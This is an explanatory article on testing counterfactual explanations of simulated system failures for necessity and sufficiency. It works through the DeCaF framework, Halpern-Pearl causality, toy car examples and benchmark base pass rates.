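# Testing explanations of system failures for necessity and sufficiency

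## Failing runs, repaired runs and the two questions

A counterfactual explanation of a failure describes what would have had to be different for the failure not to occur. Engineers who test cars, aircraft controllers and similar machines in simulation use such explanations for debugging. Starting from a simulated run that went wrong, a program searches for a small change to the inputs that makes the same system behave correctly. That change is the explanation. For example, the engine would have stayed below its speed limit with less throttle in the first seven seconds. Many changes can turn a failure into a success, but some explain very little. Researchers use two tests, one for necessity and one for sufficiency, to tell the better explanations from the worse.

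### Runs, requirements and repairs

The system under test is often a cyber-physical system, meaning software that controls a physical machine. Examples are a gearbox controller, an adaptive cruise control and a neural network that steers a car. The tester does not need to know how the system works inside. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, treat a simulated self-driving car as a black box and assume only that they can run it. They give the simulator a description of the surroundings and a starting state, and it computes a trajectory, which is the sequence of states the system passes through.

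A requirement is a condition on the trajectory, such as the engine speed staying below a limit or the car reaching the end of the track without a collision. Checking the trajectory against the requirement gives the verdict, pass or fail. Some studies record more than pass or fail. In the car experiments, the verdict is 1 for a clean finish and −i for a crash on or near obstacle number i, so an analyst can tell whether a particular crash no longer happens. Avoiding that crash is a weaker result than passing, because a car that steers clear of obstacle 6 still fails if it hits obstacle 2.

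An intervention sets some inputs to chosen values and leaves the others unchanged, and the simulator then computes the consequences. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) intervene on the same kind of scene by moving or removing an obstacle, after which the controller drives the altered track. They explicitly assume that only the environment varies between runs, so the same inputs always give the same trajectory and any change in the verdict must come from the intervention. A system that draws random numbers as it runs breaks this assumption.

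A failing run is a simulation in which the system violates its requirement. A repair is a changed version of that run's inputs, proposed as an explanation of the failure. The inputs it alters are called the changed inputs, and those that keep their values from the failing run are called the remaining inputs. The repair is valid if the system meets its requirement when run again on the new inputs. In symbols, if M is the system, φ is the requirement and u is an input for which M(u) violates φ, a valid repair is an altered input u′ for which M(u′) satisfies φ. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) defines a counterfactual in the same way (CPS is short for cyber-physical systems).

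The word "repair" can mislead, because a repair changes the test and leaves the system as it was. Suppose a braking routine contains a programming error that matters only at high speed. Lowering the speed is a valid repair, but the error remains. An engineer who reads the repair learns something about when the system fails, but may not know which line of code to look at. In *Causal Testing*, Johnson, Brun and Meliou (2018) make a similar complaint about debugging tools that reduce a failing input to the smallest part that still fails, because a smaller input does not explain why the code is faulty. A repair can exist even when the code has no error, since some tests fail because they break an assumption about the environment or push the system beyond the conditions it was designed for. Ghazal and colleagues therefore present their own method as a "first-line tool" that works on inputs, for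 use when engineers cannot see inside the system or when intervening in it is impractical.

### How DeCaF generates repairs

That method is DeCaF, a framework for debugging systems modelled in Simulink, a widely used simulation environment. The inputs to these systems are signals, such as the position of a throttle over fifty seconds. A signal can take a different value at every instant, so a search would have too many values to vary. DeCaF therefore encodes each signal as a few control points spread evenly over the run and holds the signal constant from one point to the next, which reduces a whole test to a short list of numbers. An explanation can then refer to a single entry in the list, which specifies both a value and a stretch of time, but it cannot pick out a stretch shorter than the gap between two control points.

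DeCaF next searches for examples of failure using robustness, which measures how close an input comes to violating a requirement (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*). For a speed limit of 4,750 revolutions per minute (rpm), the robustness of a run is the smallest value of the limit minus the engine speed during the time the requirement covers. A run that peaks at 4,700 rpm has robustness 50, and a run that peaks at 4,800 rpm has robustness −50, where the negative value means failure.

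The search uses simulated annealing to find inputs with low robustness. It begins with a random input of robustness r, alters it slightly to get a candidate of robustness r′, and moves to the candidate if r′ is lower. Otherwise, it moves there with probability e^(−(r′ − r)/t), where the temperature t shrinks by a constant factor at every step. For example, if a candidate is 50 rpm safer than the current input, and so worse for finding failures, the search accepts it with probability 0.37 at t = 50 and below 0.01 at t = 10. The search can therefore escape a local minimum early on, and later it settles. Ghazal and colleagues ran 30 searches per requirement on one of their three systems and 50 on the other two, with at most 300 steps in each search.

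Each search adds one test to the collection, the input with the lowest robustness it found. The test is labelled "fail" if that robustness is negative and "pass" otherwise. The passing tests are therefore near misses, since each is the input closest to failure that its search found, though the paper does not discuss this at length.

DeCaF then trains a machine-learning model on the collection, with the control points as features and the verdict as the label. The evaluation compared two decision-tree methods (the M5 model tree and the random forest), a support vector machine and the rule learner RIPPER. M5 and the random forest did best, and the rest of the evaluation uses only those two. The paper calls the trained model a "causal model", although it captures only the correlation between inputs and verdicts. DeCaF uses it in place of the slow simulator to search through possible repairs,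 but not to decide which repairs are valid.

The repairs themselves come from DiCE, a software library for generating counterfactuals, which offers three ways of looking for them:

- Random search. DiCE makes many copies of the failing input and replaces one randomly chosen value in each with a random value from the permitted range. In the next round it replaces another, and so on, and it keeps the copies that the learned model classifies as passing.
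- A genetic algorithm. It maintains a population of candidates and recombines and mutates them over many generations. Candidates that the learned model already classifies as passing evolve towards the original input. The others evolve towards the boundary between fail and pass.
- Nearest neighbours. DiCE stores the known tests in a KD-tree, a data structure for fast look-up of nearby points, and returns the closest ones in the passing class.

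All three methods look for inputs that flip the verdict and stay close to the failing input, and DeCaF also aims for a varied and plausible set of up to seven repairs per failure. The methods differ in what they treat as a change. Random search starts from the failing input and alters it value by value. A nearest neighbour is a different test, which may differ from the failing one at every control point, including many unrelated to the failure. However, DiCE has an optional last step that moves altered values back towards the originals as long as the model's prediction holds.

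The last check matters most because the learned model can be wrong. In the DiCE documentation, a counterfactual is valid if the learned model gives the desired output for it. DeCaF runs each candidate in the simulator again and computes its robustness there. A candidate is a valid repair only if it meets the requirement in this re-run.

DeCaF finally infers a success assertion from the valid repairs for a failure. This is a rule of the form "if these control points lie within these bounds, the system passes". The rule summarises the repairs, and Ghazal and colleagues do not claim that it describes everything that passes.

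### The automatic transmission

Their main example is an automatic transmission, a benchmark model derived from one by MathWorks, the company behind Simulink. The controller chooses a gear from 1 to 4 in response to throttle, brake, engine load, engine speed and vehicle speed. The test supplies throttle and brake signals over 50 seconds. The throttle signal has 7 control points between 0 and 100, and the brake signal has 3 between 0 and 325. In the failing run, the engine speed exceeds 4,750 rpm within 10 seconds. The repair changes 3 of the 10 control points.

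| Changed control point | Period it governs | Bound in the success assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle, point 1 | 0 to 7.14 s | at most 54.50 |
| Throttle, point 6 | 35.71 to 42.86 s | at most 59.30 |
| Brake, point 2 | 16.67 to 33.33 s | at least 212.30 |

The paper is not quite consistent about these periods. It gives 42.46 seconds for the end of the sixth throttle period, but seven equal periods would put it at 42.86. Its general definition also divides the duration by one less than the number of points, which would make the periods 8.33 and 25 seconds long, but its example divides by the number of points.

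The transmission model is a standard problem in the yearly competition on which Khandait and colleagues report. One of the competition's requirements, AT2, limits engine speed to below 4,750 rpm during the first 10 seconds only, and the description of the failing run fits it. If AT2 is the requirement in the example, the run has either passed or failed by second 10. The middle column lists a firmer brake from second 16.67 and a lighter throttle from second 35.71, which would both come too late to affect the result, so only the first throttle change can have made the run pass. The repair is still valid, because the system passes with all three changes in place.

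### A toy system

A transmission is impossible to work through by hand, so the arithmetic here uses a much smaller system, a car that must stop before it reaches an obstacle. The system has three yes-or-no inputs: S, the car is slow; E, it brakes early; and D, the road is dry. The car passes if it stops in time, which happens when S holds or when E and D both hold.

| Case | S (slow) | E (early braking) | D (dry road) | Verdict |
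|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | fail |
| 2 | no | no | yes | fail |
| 3 | no | yes | no | fail |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | pass |
| 5 | yes | no | no | pass |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | pass |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | pass |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | pass |

If case 1 is the failing run, each of the five passing cases is a valid repair of it. Slowing the car is enough (case 5), and so are early braking and a dry road together (case 4). Changing all three inputs also works (case 8). Early braking alone is an invalid repair because it leads to case 3, which fails.

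### The two questions

The five valid repairs of case 1 are not equally good explanations, and validity cannot rank them. An engineer would like to know two things about a repair.

The *necessity* question is whether the failure returns when we undo the changes. Undoing all of them merely restores the failing run, so the question is informative only when we undo some changes and keep others.

The *sufficiency* question is whether the system still passes when we keep the changes and vary the other inputs. A context is one setting of everything the explanation does not include. If an explanation includes only early braking, its contexts in the toy system are the four combinations of S and D.

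The validity check carries out only one new run, with every change in place and every remaining input as it was in the failing run. Both questions concern other runs. Necessity depends on the runs in which some but not all of the changes are in place. A repair with k changes has 2^k − 2 of these, which makes six for the three changes to the transmission. A repair with one change has none, and its necessity follows from the failure of the original run. Sufficiency depends on runs in which the remaining inputs vary. In the transmission example, these inputs are the other seven control points, each with a continuous range of values.

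In the toy system, a valid repair can fail the test of necessity or the test of sufficiency. Changing case 1 so that the car is slow and the road is dry gives case 6, which passes. But the slow car also passes on a wet road (case 5), so the dry road was unnecessary, which case 6 alone does not show. In case 2, a fast car brakes late on a dry road and fails. Making it brake early gives case 4, which passes, and the change is necessary because the car fails without it. But the fast car still crashes on a wet road when it brakes early (case 3), so the repair that works for case 2 is not sufficient when the road is wet.

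The abstract of the DeCaF paper describes the changes as "minimal, necessary, and sufficient", but the search does not guarantee necessity or sufficiency. It rewards closeness to the failing input, which discourages unnecessary changes to some extent because they add distance. But Yaacov and colleagues, who tested DeCaF against their own method, warn that counterfactuals can still include changes that were not needed to avoid the failure. The search also never tests a repair with other values of the remaining inputs, so it cannot establish sufficiency. Ghazal and colleagues therefore measure both properties afterwards in further simulations. They restore the original values of changed inputs to score necessity and randomise the remaining control points to score sufficiency.

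## Necessity: undoing the changes

When a repair changes several inputs and the system then passes, some of the changes may have contributed nothing. To find such changes, Ghazal and colleagues undo part of each valid repair. They return the changed control points of one input variable to their values in the failing run, keep the rest of the repair and simulate the system again. They repeat this for each input variable. If the failure returns, they call the changes necessary. The necessity score is the share of valid repairs whose changes are necessary.

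The toy car passes if it is slow (S), or if it brakes early (E) on a dry road (D). In the failing run, it is fast and brakes late on a wet road. The table names each repair by its changes, so {E, D} makes the car brake early and the road dry. Each entry is the verdict after undoing one change and keeping the others.

| Repair | Undo S | Undo E | Undo D |
|---|---|---|---|
| {S} | fail | | |
| {E, D} | | fail | fail |
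| {S, E} | fail | pass | |
| {S, D} | fail | | pass |
| {S, E, D} | pass | pass | pass |

Both changes in {E, D} are necessary, because a fast car stops in time only if it brakes early and the road is dry. In {S, E}, only the lower speed is necessary. In {S, E, D}, undoing any one change does not bring the failure back, although undoing all three does.

### How many reversals must fail, and of what

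Ghazal and colleagues ask whether removing "any" of the changes makes the system fail again, which could mean every change or at least one. If every reversal must bring the failure back, only {S} and {E, D} count as necessary, and the toy system's score is 2/5, or 0.4. If one such reversal is enough, {S, E} and {S, D} count too, and the score is 0.8. The strict reading suits the purpose better because, under the lenient one, {S, E} counts as necessary even though early braking does nothing there. The description of the procedure also leaves open whether to score repairs or individual changes. The five repairs contain ten changes, five of them necessary, so scoring changes would give 0.5.

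It is also unclear which changes should be undone together, because the procedure refers both to control-point values and to "each system input variable". The transmission's throttle is one input variable with seven control points, so a tester could undo all the throttle changes together or undo the change at each control point separately.

Suppose that S and E are two control points of a single pedal signal, with S setting the speed and E the braking, while D remains a separate input. Undoing the pedal signal in {S, E} now undoes the whole repair, so the failure returns and the repair counts as necessary. In {S, E, D}, undoing the pedal signal leaves a fast car that brakes late on a dry road, and the car fails. Undoing the dry road leaves a slow car, which passes. The same five repairs can therefore score anywhere from 0.4 to 1.

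| Unit of reversal | Every reversal must fail | One failing reversal is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Control point | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Whole signal | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Whole signals score higher because no change in the toy system, whether slowing the car, braking earlier or drying the road, ever turns a pass into a fail. Undoing more changes at once can therefore only make a failure more likely. In a system whose changes can interfere with each other, whole signals may score lower.

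The published results suggest that Ghazal and colleagues undid whole signals. Their adaptive cruise control has a necessity score of 1.00 in all six DeCaF configurations, and the only input they name for it is the acceleration of the car in front. If that is its only input, undoing the signal always restores the failing run. They also report that the nearest-neighbour repairs for this system changed every control point. If they had undone control points separately and used the strict reading, a score of 1.00 would mean that every control point in those repairs was necessary, which is hard to believe. The lenient reading with separate control points is harder to rule out.

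### Scores known before the test

If a repair changes only one unit, as in the cruise control example, undoing it restores the failing run. In a deterministic simulator, such a repair therefore always scores 1, and the extra simulation provides no information.

This matters when comparing methods that generate repairs of different sizes. Random search has the highest average necessity scores in the DeCaF study, which Ghazal and colleagues attribute to its narrow, local search. They say it typically changes a single control point. But single-point repairs of any quality would score high, including ones that move the control point much further than needed, because the test undoes each change completely. If lowering the throttle from 80 to 20 prevents a failure, the change counts as necessary even if lowering it to 70 would have been enough.

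The test also covers only one alternative value, the one from the failing run. If a repair raises the brake from 200 to 250 and the system still passes when the brake is set back to 200, the change was unnecessary. The brake may still be relevant, though, because the system might fail with no braking at all.

### The transmission repair

For the automatic transmission, we can work out the result of the reversal test without a simulator if the requirement is AT2, which covers only the first 10 seconds. Of the repair's three changes, only the one to throttle point 1 comes early enough to affect the verdict.

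| What the tester undoes | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Throttle, point 1 | fail |
| Throttle, point 6 | pass |
| Brake, point 2 | pass |
| Whole throttle signal (points 1 and 6) | fail |
| Whole brake signal (point 2) | pass |

Undoing throttle point 1 makes the inputs identical to those of the failing run until after second 10, so the engine overspeeds again. Testing each control point separately therefore shows that one change is necessary and two are idle. Testing each signal as a whole shows that the throttle change is necessary and the brake change is not, but it doesn't show that half of the throttle change was idle. With either unit, the repair fails the necessity test under the strict reading and passes under the lenient one.

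If the same repair had no brake change, a test per signal would give it a perfect score under the strict reading, because undoing the throttle change undoes the whole repair. A test per control point would still reject it, because point 6 is idle. This is a good reason to test control points separately when the timing of a change is part of the explanation, as it is in DeCaF. The success assertion for the transmission bounds both later control points. If AT2 is the requirement, two extra simulations would have been enough to remove them.

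The change that remains has some independent support from ATheNA, a tool described in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026). ATheNA looks for violations of the competition's requirements, and its developers choose by hand what it should aim for in each case. For AT2, they chose a high average throttle over the first 8 seconds, followed by a low average brake over the first 25. If the requirement in the example covered all 50 seconds, the later changes might also be needed to keep the engine speed down later in the run, and only the simulations could show whether they were.

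### Redundant changes and the but-for test

Undoing a change to see whether the failure returns is a version of the but-for test. Courts use this test to decide whether an act caused an injury, by asking whether the injury would have happened without the act. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases and traces the idea to David Hume. The reversal test applies it to a good outcome, asking whether the repaired run would still have passed without one of the changes. This differs from asking which elements of the failing run were necessary for the failure.

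The but-for test is known to fail when either of two events would have been enough to cause the outcome. Suppose an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have burned the forest down. The forest would still have burned without the match or without the lightning, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) call this over-determination and illustrate it with two arsonists in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*.

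The repair {S, E, D} is over-determined in the same way. The low speed is enough for the car to pass, and so is early braking on a dry road. Undoing any one change leaves at least one of these conditions in place, so the car still passes.

The reversal test cannot distinguish a change that has a backup from one that has no effect. Early braking has no effect in {S, E}, because it never changes the verdict on a wet road. In {S, E, D}, it is half of a second way to pass. Undoing early braking gives "pass" for both sets. An engineer who deleted every change that tested as unnecessary would be right about {S, E}, but would delete all of {S, E, D} and be left with the failing run.

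### Testing under altered circumstances

In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential remedy, which is to apply the but-for test after changing some of the other circumstances. In the forest example, the fire depends on the match when there is no lightning, so the match is a cause. By the same argument, the lightning is also a cause.

Their definition describes the world with variables and equations that link them. X having the value x is a cause of an outcome O if three conditions hold. First, X = x and O both actually happened. Second, O would not have happened under some other value x′ of X and some setting w of other variables W, written [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬O. Third, X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would also qualify. The definition also restricts which settings w the test may use.

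In {S, E, D}, we can test early braking by first making the car fast again. It still passes because it brakes early on a dry road. If we then undo the early braking as well, it crashes, so early braking is a cause of the pass. The same steps work for the dry road. To test the low speed, we undo the early braking first. In {S, E}, no combination of reversals makes the verdict depend on early braking, since the car fails whenever it is fast. Undoing other changes first therefore shows that early braking is idle in {S, E} but redundant in {S, E, D}, which single reversals could not show.

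This works because we altered only inputs that the repair had changed, and only back to their failing values. The original definition allowed other changes too, and it gave the wrong answer in a case with the same logic as the toy car. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. A's loading should not count as a cause of the death, but the original definition counts it as one because the death would depend on it if B shot and C did not. The repair {S, E} has the same structure, with early braking in place of A loading the gun, a dry road in place of B shooting, and low speed in place of C loading and shooting. The original definition would therefore call early braking a cause of the pass, because it would have mattered if the car had been fast and the road dry.

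Halpern and Pearl had foreseen the general problem, and the online edition of their paper, *Causes and Explanations* (2013), describes one clause of the definition as an attempt to counteract the "permissiveness" of the altered circumstances. The clause was too weak for the prisoner case, and they strengthened it in 2005. The outcome must now still occur when the supposed cause is present, even if only some of the alterations are made. Suppose that C does not shoot and that B, as in reality, does not shoot either. The prisoner then survives although A loaded the gun, so the loading no longer counts as a cause. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2024), which covers failures of an aircraft autopilot and two learned controllers, still states the older clause, and as written it has the same flaw.

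Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaces these clauses with a simpler rule. The test may hold other variables at their actual values but may not give them new ones. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) expresses a similar idea without equations. It counts A as a cause of B if there is some fact C such that, had A been false and C still true, B would have been false.

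The simpler rule is easy to apply to a repair. The inputs to a simulation do not influence each other, so undoing one change leaves the others in place, and holding them fixed adds nothing. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) treats but-for causes as the special case in which the test holds nothing else fixed. The causes of a pass are then the smallest groups of changes that bring the failure back when undone together. In {S, E, D}, these groups are {S, E} and {S, D}, so every change is part of a cause. In {S, E}, the only group is {S}, so early braking is again not part of a cause.

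Holding variables fixed makes a difference when the model also contains intermediate events. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, it has the same form as the forest fire and doesn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Halpern adds variables for whose rock hits the bottle. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle survives when Suzy does not throw, so her throw is the cause. A reversal test that uses only inputs and verdicts has no such variables, so it can't distinguish between two changes that could each have prevented a crash, even if one took effect first.

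The length of an explanation also depends on the circumstances that a test allows. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (2024) analyses systems with timing requirements. In one of its examples, the but-for cause of a violation consists of two actions by the same component, because changing either one alone does not prevent the violation. If the test may also reset the component's state after the second action to its value in the original run, the first action alone is a cause.

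### The objection to altered circumstances

The main objection is that the equations do not determine which altered circumstances are reasonable. In an example Halpern discusses in the 2008 paper, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim drinks it and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. But the victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is a match or lightning. A definition that uses only the equations therefore cannot accept the match as a cause and reject the antidote.

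Halpern responds by ranking possible situations by how normal they are and letting the test use only those at least as normal as the actual one. Poisoning is abnormal, so the test may not use a situation in which the coffee was poisoned. But the ranking in the paper does not quite produce this result. It gives rank 1 both to coffee with only an antidote and to coffee with only poison, and the rule permits comparisons between equal ranks. Halpern permitted these comparisons because otherwise no single voter would be a cause of a 6–5 election result when all voting patterns are equally normal. The 2015 paper suggests instead that the two coffee situations are incomparable, which excludes the poisoned one. It also avoids most of the difficulty, since the modified definition makes the antidote only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison.

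Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017), in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, argue more broadly that researchers have revised these definitions one counterexample at a time, without first settling what a definition should achieve. They also show that whether something counts as a cause can depend on how the model is written. For example, a lamp has three switches, A, B and C, each with three positions, and it lights when at least two switches agree. Equivalently, it lights when at least one position is unused. B and C agree, and A is in a different position. Under Halpern's modified definition, A's position is not a cause of the light in a model that uses the first description. It is a cause in a model that uses the second, which has extra variables for the unused positions, even though the lamp always behaves identically in both.

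These objections have less force against the reversal of repairs. The altered values come from the failing run, so the tester does not have to invent them. Suppose the failing run had poison in the coffee and no antidote, and a repair removed the poison and added the antidote. It is natural to ask what happens when the poison returns. A black-box simulator also has no internal equations to rewrite. But mixing values from two runs can still produce an odd situation, such as a driver pressing the throttle and brake together, which the transmission benchmark explicitly permits. Choosing between signals and control points is also a choice of variables, and it changed the toy system's strict score from 0.4 to 0.6.

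### One change at a time or every smaller repair

The strict test guarantees that no single change can be dropped, but a smaller part of the repair may still work. For example, a car approaches obstacles on a four-lane road where lanes 1 and 3 are blocked ahead and lanes 2 and 4 are free. The car starts in lane 1 and crashes. A repair adds three lane changes before the obstacles, each moving the car one lane to the left.

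| Lane changes in place | Final lane | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | fail |
| 1 | 2 | pass |
| 2 | 3 | fail |
| 3 | 4 | pass |

The full repair makes three lane changes and takes the car to lane 4, where it passes. Undoing any one of them leaves the car in lane 3, where it crashes, so all three count as necessary under the strict test. A single lane change would also have been enough, but the test doesn't detect this because it never undoes two changes together.

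The example needs at least three changes, because with two, undoing each in turn tests every smaller repair. It also needs changes that can do harm, as the second lane change does by moving the car out of a free lane. In a system like the toy car, where changes can only help, the two properties coincide. If some smaller part of a repair is valid, undoing a single change outside that part leaves the valid part in place. The other remaining changes do no harm, so the system passes, and the test shows that the undone change was dispensable.

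A tester can shrink a repair by permanently undoing a change that isn't necessary, then testing the changes that are left. The result depends on the order in which changes are undone. Starting from {S, E, D}, undoing the low speed first leaves {E, D}, in which both changes are necessary. Undoing early braking first leaves {S, D}, in which the dry road is unnecessary, so the process ends at {S}. No smaller part of {E, D} or {S} is a valid repair, so the failing run has two minimal repairs with no change in common.

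Checking every smaller part of a repair takes many simulations. For a repair that alters all ten of the transmission's control points, undoing each change once takes 10 simulations, but trying every smaller combination takes up to 1,022. Search methods are therefore designed to avoid running most of them.

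## Sufficiency: keeping the changes and varying everything else

Even if every change in a repair is necessary, the repair may work only under the conditions of one failing run. To test whether it works under other conditions, Ghazal and colleagues keep the changed control points of each valid repair at their new values and give every other control point a random value from its permitted range. They simulate 50 such variants and check each one against the requirement. The sufficiency score is the share of variants that pass.

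For the transmission repair, the sufficiency test keeps throttle points 1 and 6 and brake point 2, and redraws the other seven control points. If the requirement is AT2, five of those seven come too late to affect the verdict, so the 50 runs vary only two inputs that can affect it, throttle point 2 and brake point 1.

The validity check tests the same changes in only one context, that of the failing run. If the remaining inputs are a few yes-or-no values and the tester tries every combination, a valid repair always scores above zero, because the combinations include the context in which it already passed. If the remaining inputs are continuous, a valid repair can score zero, because random draws will almost never reproduce that context.

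DeCaF's evaluation also includes a measure called safety, which varies the changed control points within the bounds of the success assertion and keeps the remaining ones as they were in the failing run. Neither measure fully tests the assertion, because the assertion sets no condition on the remaining control points. A full test for the transmission would have to vary the three changed points within their bounds and the other seven across their full ranges at the same time.

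### What a score has to beat

The toy car from earlier is fast and brakes late on a dry road, and the repair is early braking, {E}. The table shows the result in each of the four contexts.

| Speed | Road | With early braking | With late braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | dry | pass | fail |
| fast | wet | fail | fail |
| slow | dry | pass | pass |
| slow | wet | pass | pass |

The repair passes in three of the four contexts, so its sufficiency score is 0.75. But a slow car passes however late it brakes, so two of the three passes would have happened without the repair. To judge the score, we need the base pass rate, which is the share of runs that pass without the repair when the other inputs vary in the same way.

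"Without the repair" can mean that the tester puts the changed inputs back to their failing values, which gives 2/4, or 0.5, for the toy car. It can also mean that the tester lets them vary along with everything else, which gives 5/8, or 0.625. The second figure is halfway between 0.5 and 0.75 because half of the eight cases include early braking.

The two baselines can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose an input has ten equally likely values, one of which always makes the system fail while the other nine always let it pass. The failing run has the bad value, and the repair replaces it with a good one, so the repair scores 1. The baseline with the failing value scores 0, so the repair adds 1. The baseline with random values scores 0.9, because nine of the ten values are good, and the repair seems to add only 0.1. An engineer who wants to know what would have prevented this failure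 needs the first comparison. The second is better for judging whether the repair's values are better than arbitrary ones, because many arbitrary values may also beat the first baseline. If the throttle in the failing run was unusually high, for example, almost any other throttle would.

A score means little without at least one of the baselines to compare it with. Suppose 90% of random inputs pass, and a tester scores a change that never affects the verdict. About 90% of the variants pass, so the change scores about 0.90. Both baselines are also about 0.90, so comparing the score with either one shows that the change is useless.

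A valid repair must change the verdict in the failing run, but it can fail to increase the number of passes when everything else varies. In the four-lane example, the car starts in blocked lane 1 and passes if it makes an odd number of its three possible lane changes. A repair that adds only the first lane change is valid, and the change is necessary. Varying the other two lane changes gives four contexts. The car passes in two of them with the repair and in the other two without it, so the repair prevents a crash in two contexts and causes a crash in two.

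*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) compares sufficiency to a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A classifier that predicts a pass whenever the toy car brakes early has a precision of 0.75. One that predicts a pass for every input has a precision of 0.625, so a classifier can be fairly precise without using any information about the run.

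Baselines take little work to obtain. The tester can use one batch of fully random runs for every repair for the same requirement. The baseline with failing values needs a new batch for each repair, because it depends on which inputs the repair changed. If the tester reuses the 50 contexts from the sufficiency test, random variation in the choice of contexts affects both figures alike, and each pair of runs shows whether the repair changed the verdict in that context. Formulas exist to correct a score for its baseline, but printing the two numbers side by side would by itself prevent most misreadings.

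### Base pass rates of the benchmark systems

Ghazal and colleagues do not report a base pass rate, and one cannot be calculated from their test collection. Only 40% of its 670 tests pass (402 fail), but the pass rate on random inputs could be much higher, because each test is the worst input from a search of up to 300 steps. If the system failed on only 1% of inputs and each search drew 300 inputs at random, about 95% of searches would find at least one failure, so about 95% of the tests in the collection would fail.

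The yearly competition provides better evidence. Its benchmarks include the transmission and the chasing cars, a line of five cars that DeCaF's evaluation also uses, and one of its entries draws random inputs until one fails. If a share p of random inputs fail, the first failure takes n = 1/p simulations on average, so the base pass rate is roughly 1 − 1/n. Khandait and colleagues report these averages for stepped signals, which stay constant between evenly spaced points as in DeCaF, and for signals whose shape each team chooses.

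| Requirement | Average runs to failure, stepped signals | Implied base pass rate | Average runs to failure, free shape | Implied base pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT2: engine speed below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 18.8 | 0.95 | 7.6 | 0.87 |
| AT53: third gear, once engaged, lasts 2.5 s | 1.5 | 0.33 | 18.6 | 0.95 |
| CC1: last two cars at most 40 apart | 16.4 | 0.94 | 10.4 | 0.90 |
| AT1: vehicle speed below 120 for 20 s | none found | near 1 | none found | near 1 |

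These are rough estimates from ten trials each. Part-X, a competing tool, directly estimates that 12% to 28% of the input space fails AT2 with stepped signals. The base pass rate would then be between 0.72 and 0.88 instead of 0.95, and Khandait and colleagues do not explain the difference. By any of these estimates, most random inputs satisfy AT2, so a repair could score 0.8 or more without doing anything useful.

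AT1 is an extreme case. Random testing found no failure in ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) shows how narrow the failing region is. It uses the same numbers of control points as DeCaF for the transmission's inputs but joins the points with smooth curves. With full throttle throughout and no braking, the car reaches a speed of 120.2 within 20 seconds and just breaks the limit. With full throttle at only the first three control points, it reaches 119.6 and passes. Independent random draws almost never produce such sustained acceleration. If a repair changes one or two control points and the test randomises the others, the system will almost certainly pass whether the changed points take their repaired or their failing values. The score and both baselines will then be close to 1, so the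 test cannot tell a good repair of an AT1 failure from a bad one.

### Which contexts to use

A sufficiency score depends on the contexts as well as on the repair. In the competition, AT53 passes on about a third of random inputs in one format and about 95% in the other, although the model, the requirement and the permitted ranges are the same. Watson and colleagues make the context an explicit part of the definition. They define it as a probability distribution that the analyst has to specify, which may or may not include dependencies between inputs. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also notes that the choice of distribution determines what the explanations are like, and leaves a principled way of choosing it to future work.

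The same repair of the toy car, early braking, can score almost anything.

| Contexts | With early braking | With late braking |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations, equally likely | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| At most one remaining input differs from the failing run | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Road dry 80% of the time; all cars slow on wet roads, half slow on dry ones | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Road wet 80% of the time; 90% of cars fast on any road | 0.28 | 0.10 |

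In every row, the two figures differ by the share of contexts with a fast car on a dry road, because early braking changes the verdict only in those contexts.

DeCaF uses the method in the first row, drawing each remaining input at random from its full permitted range. The ranges come from the system's specification, so the tester needs no data about how people use the system, and others can easily repeat the test. Random draws also cover conditions that nobody thought of. If all earlier tests took place on dry roads, they would still reveal that early braking does not help a fast car on a wet road.

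However, many of the draws are implausible. Full throttle can coincide with full brake, and independent control points can make the throttle jump up and down as no driver would move it. A repair can lose points for failing in such a context or gain them for passing. The results also depend on which quantity the tester draws uniformly. If the tester draws speeds uniformly between 0 and 100 km/h, half of them are above 50 km/h. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so if the tester draws braking distances uniformly instead, half of the speeds are above about 71 km/h.

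Testers can exclude implausible contexts, but they have to decide which ones those are. Some unusual contexts are still plausible. For example, a driver in a panic may well press both pedals. A natural boundary is the operational design domain, the set of conditions engineers designed the system to handle. If the system fails the sufficiency test in a variant outside that domain, the failure is not evidence against the repair.

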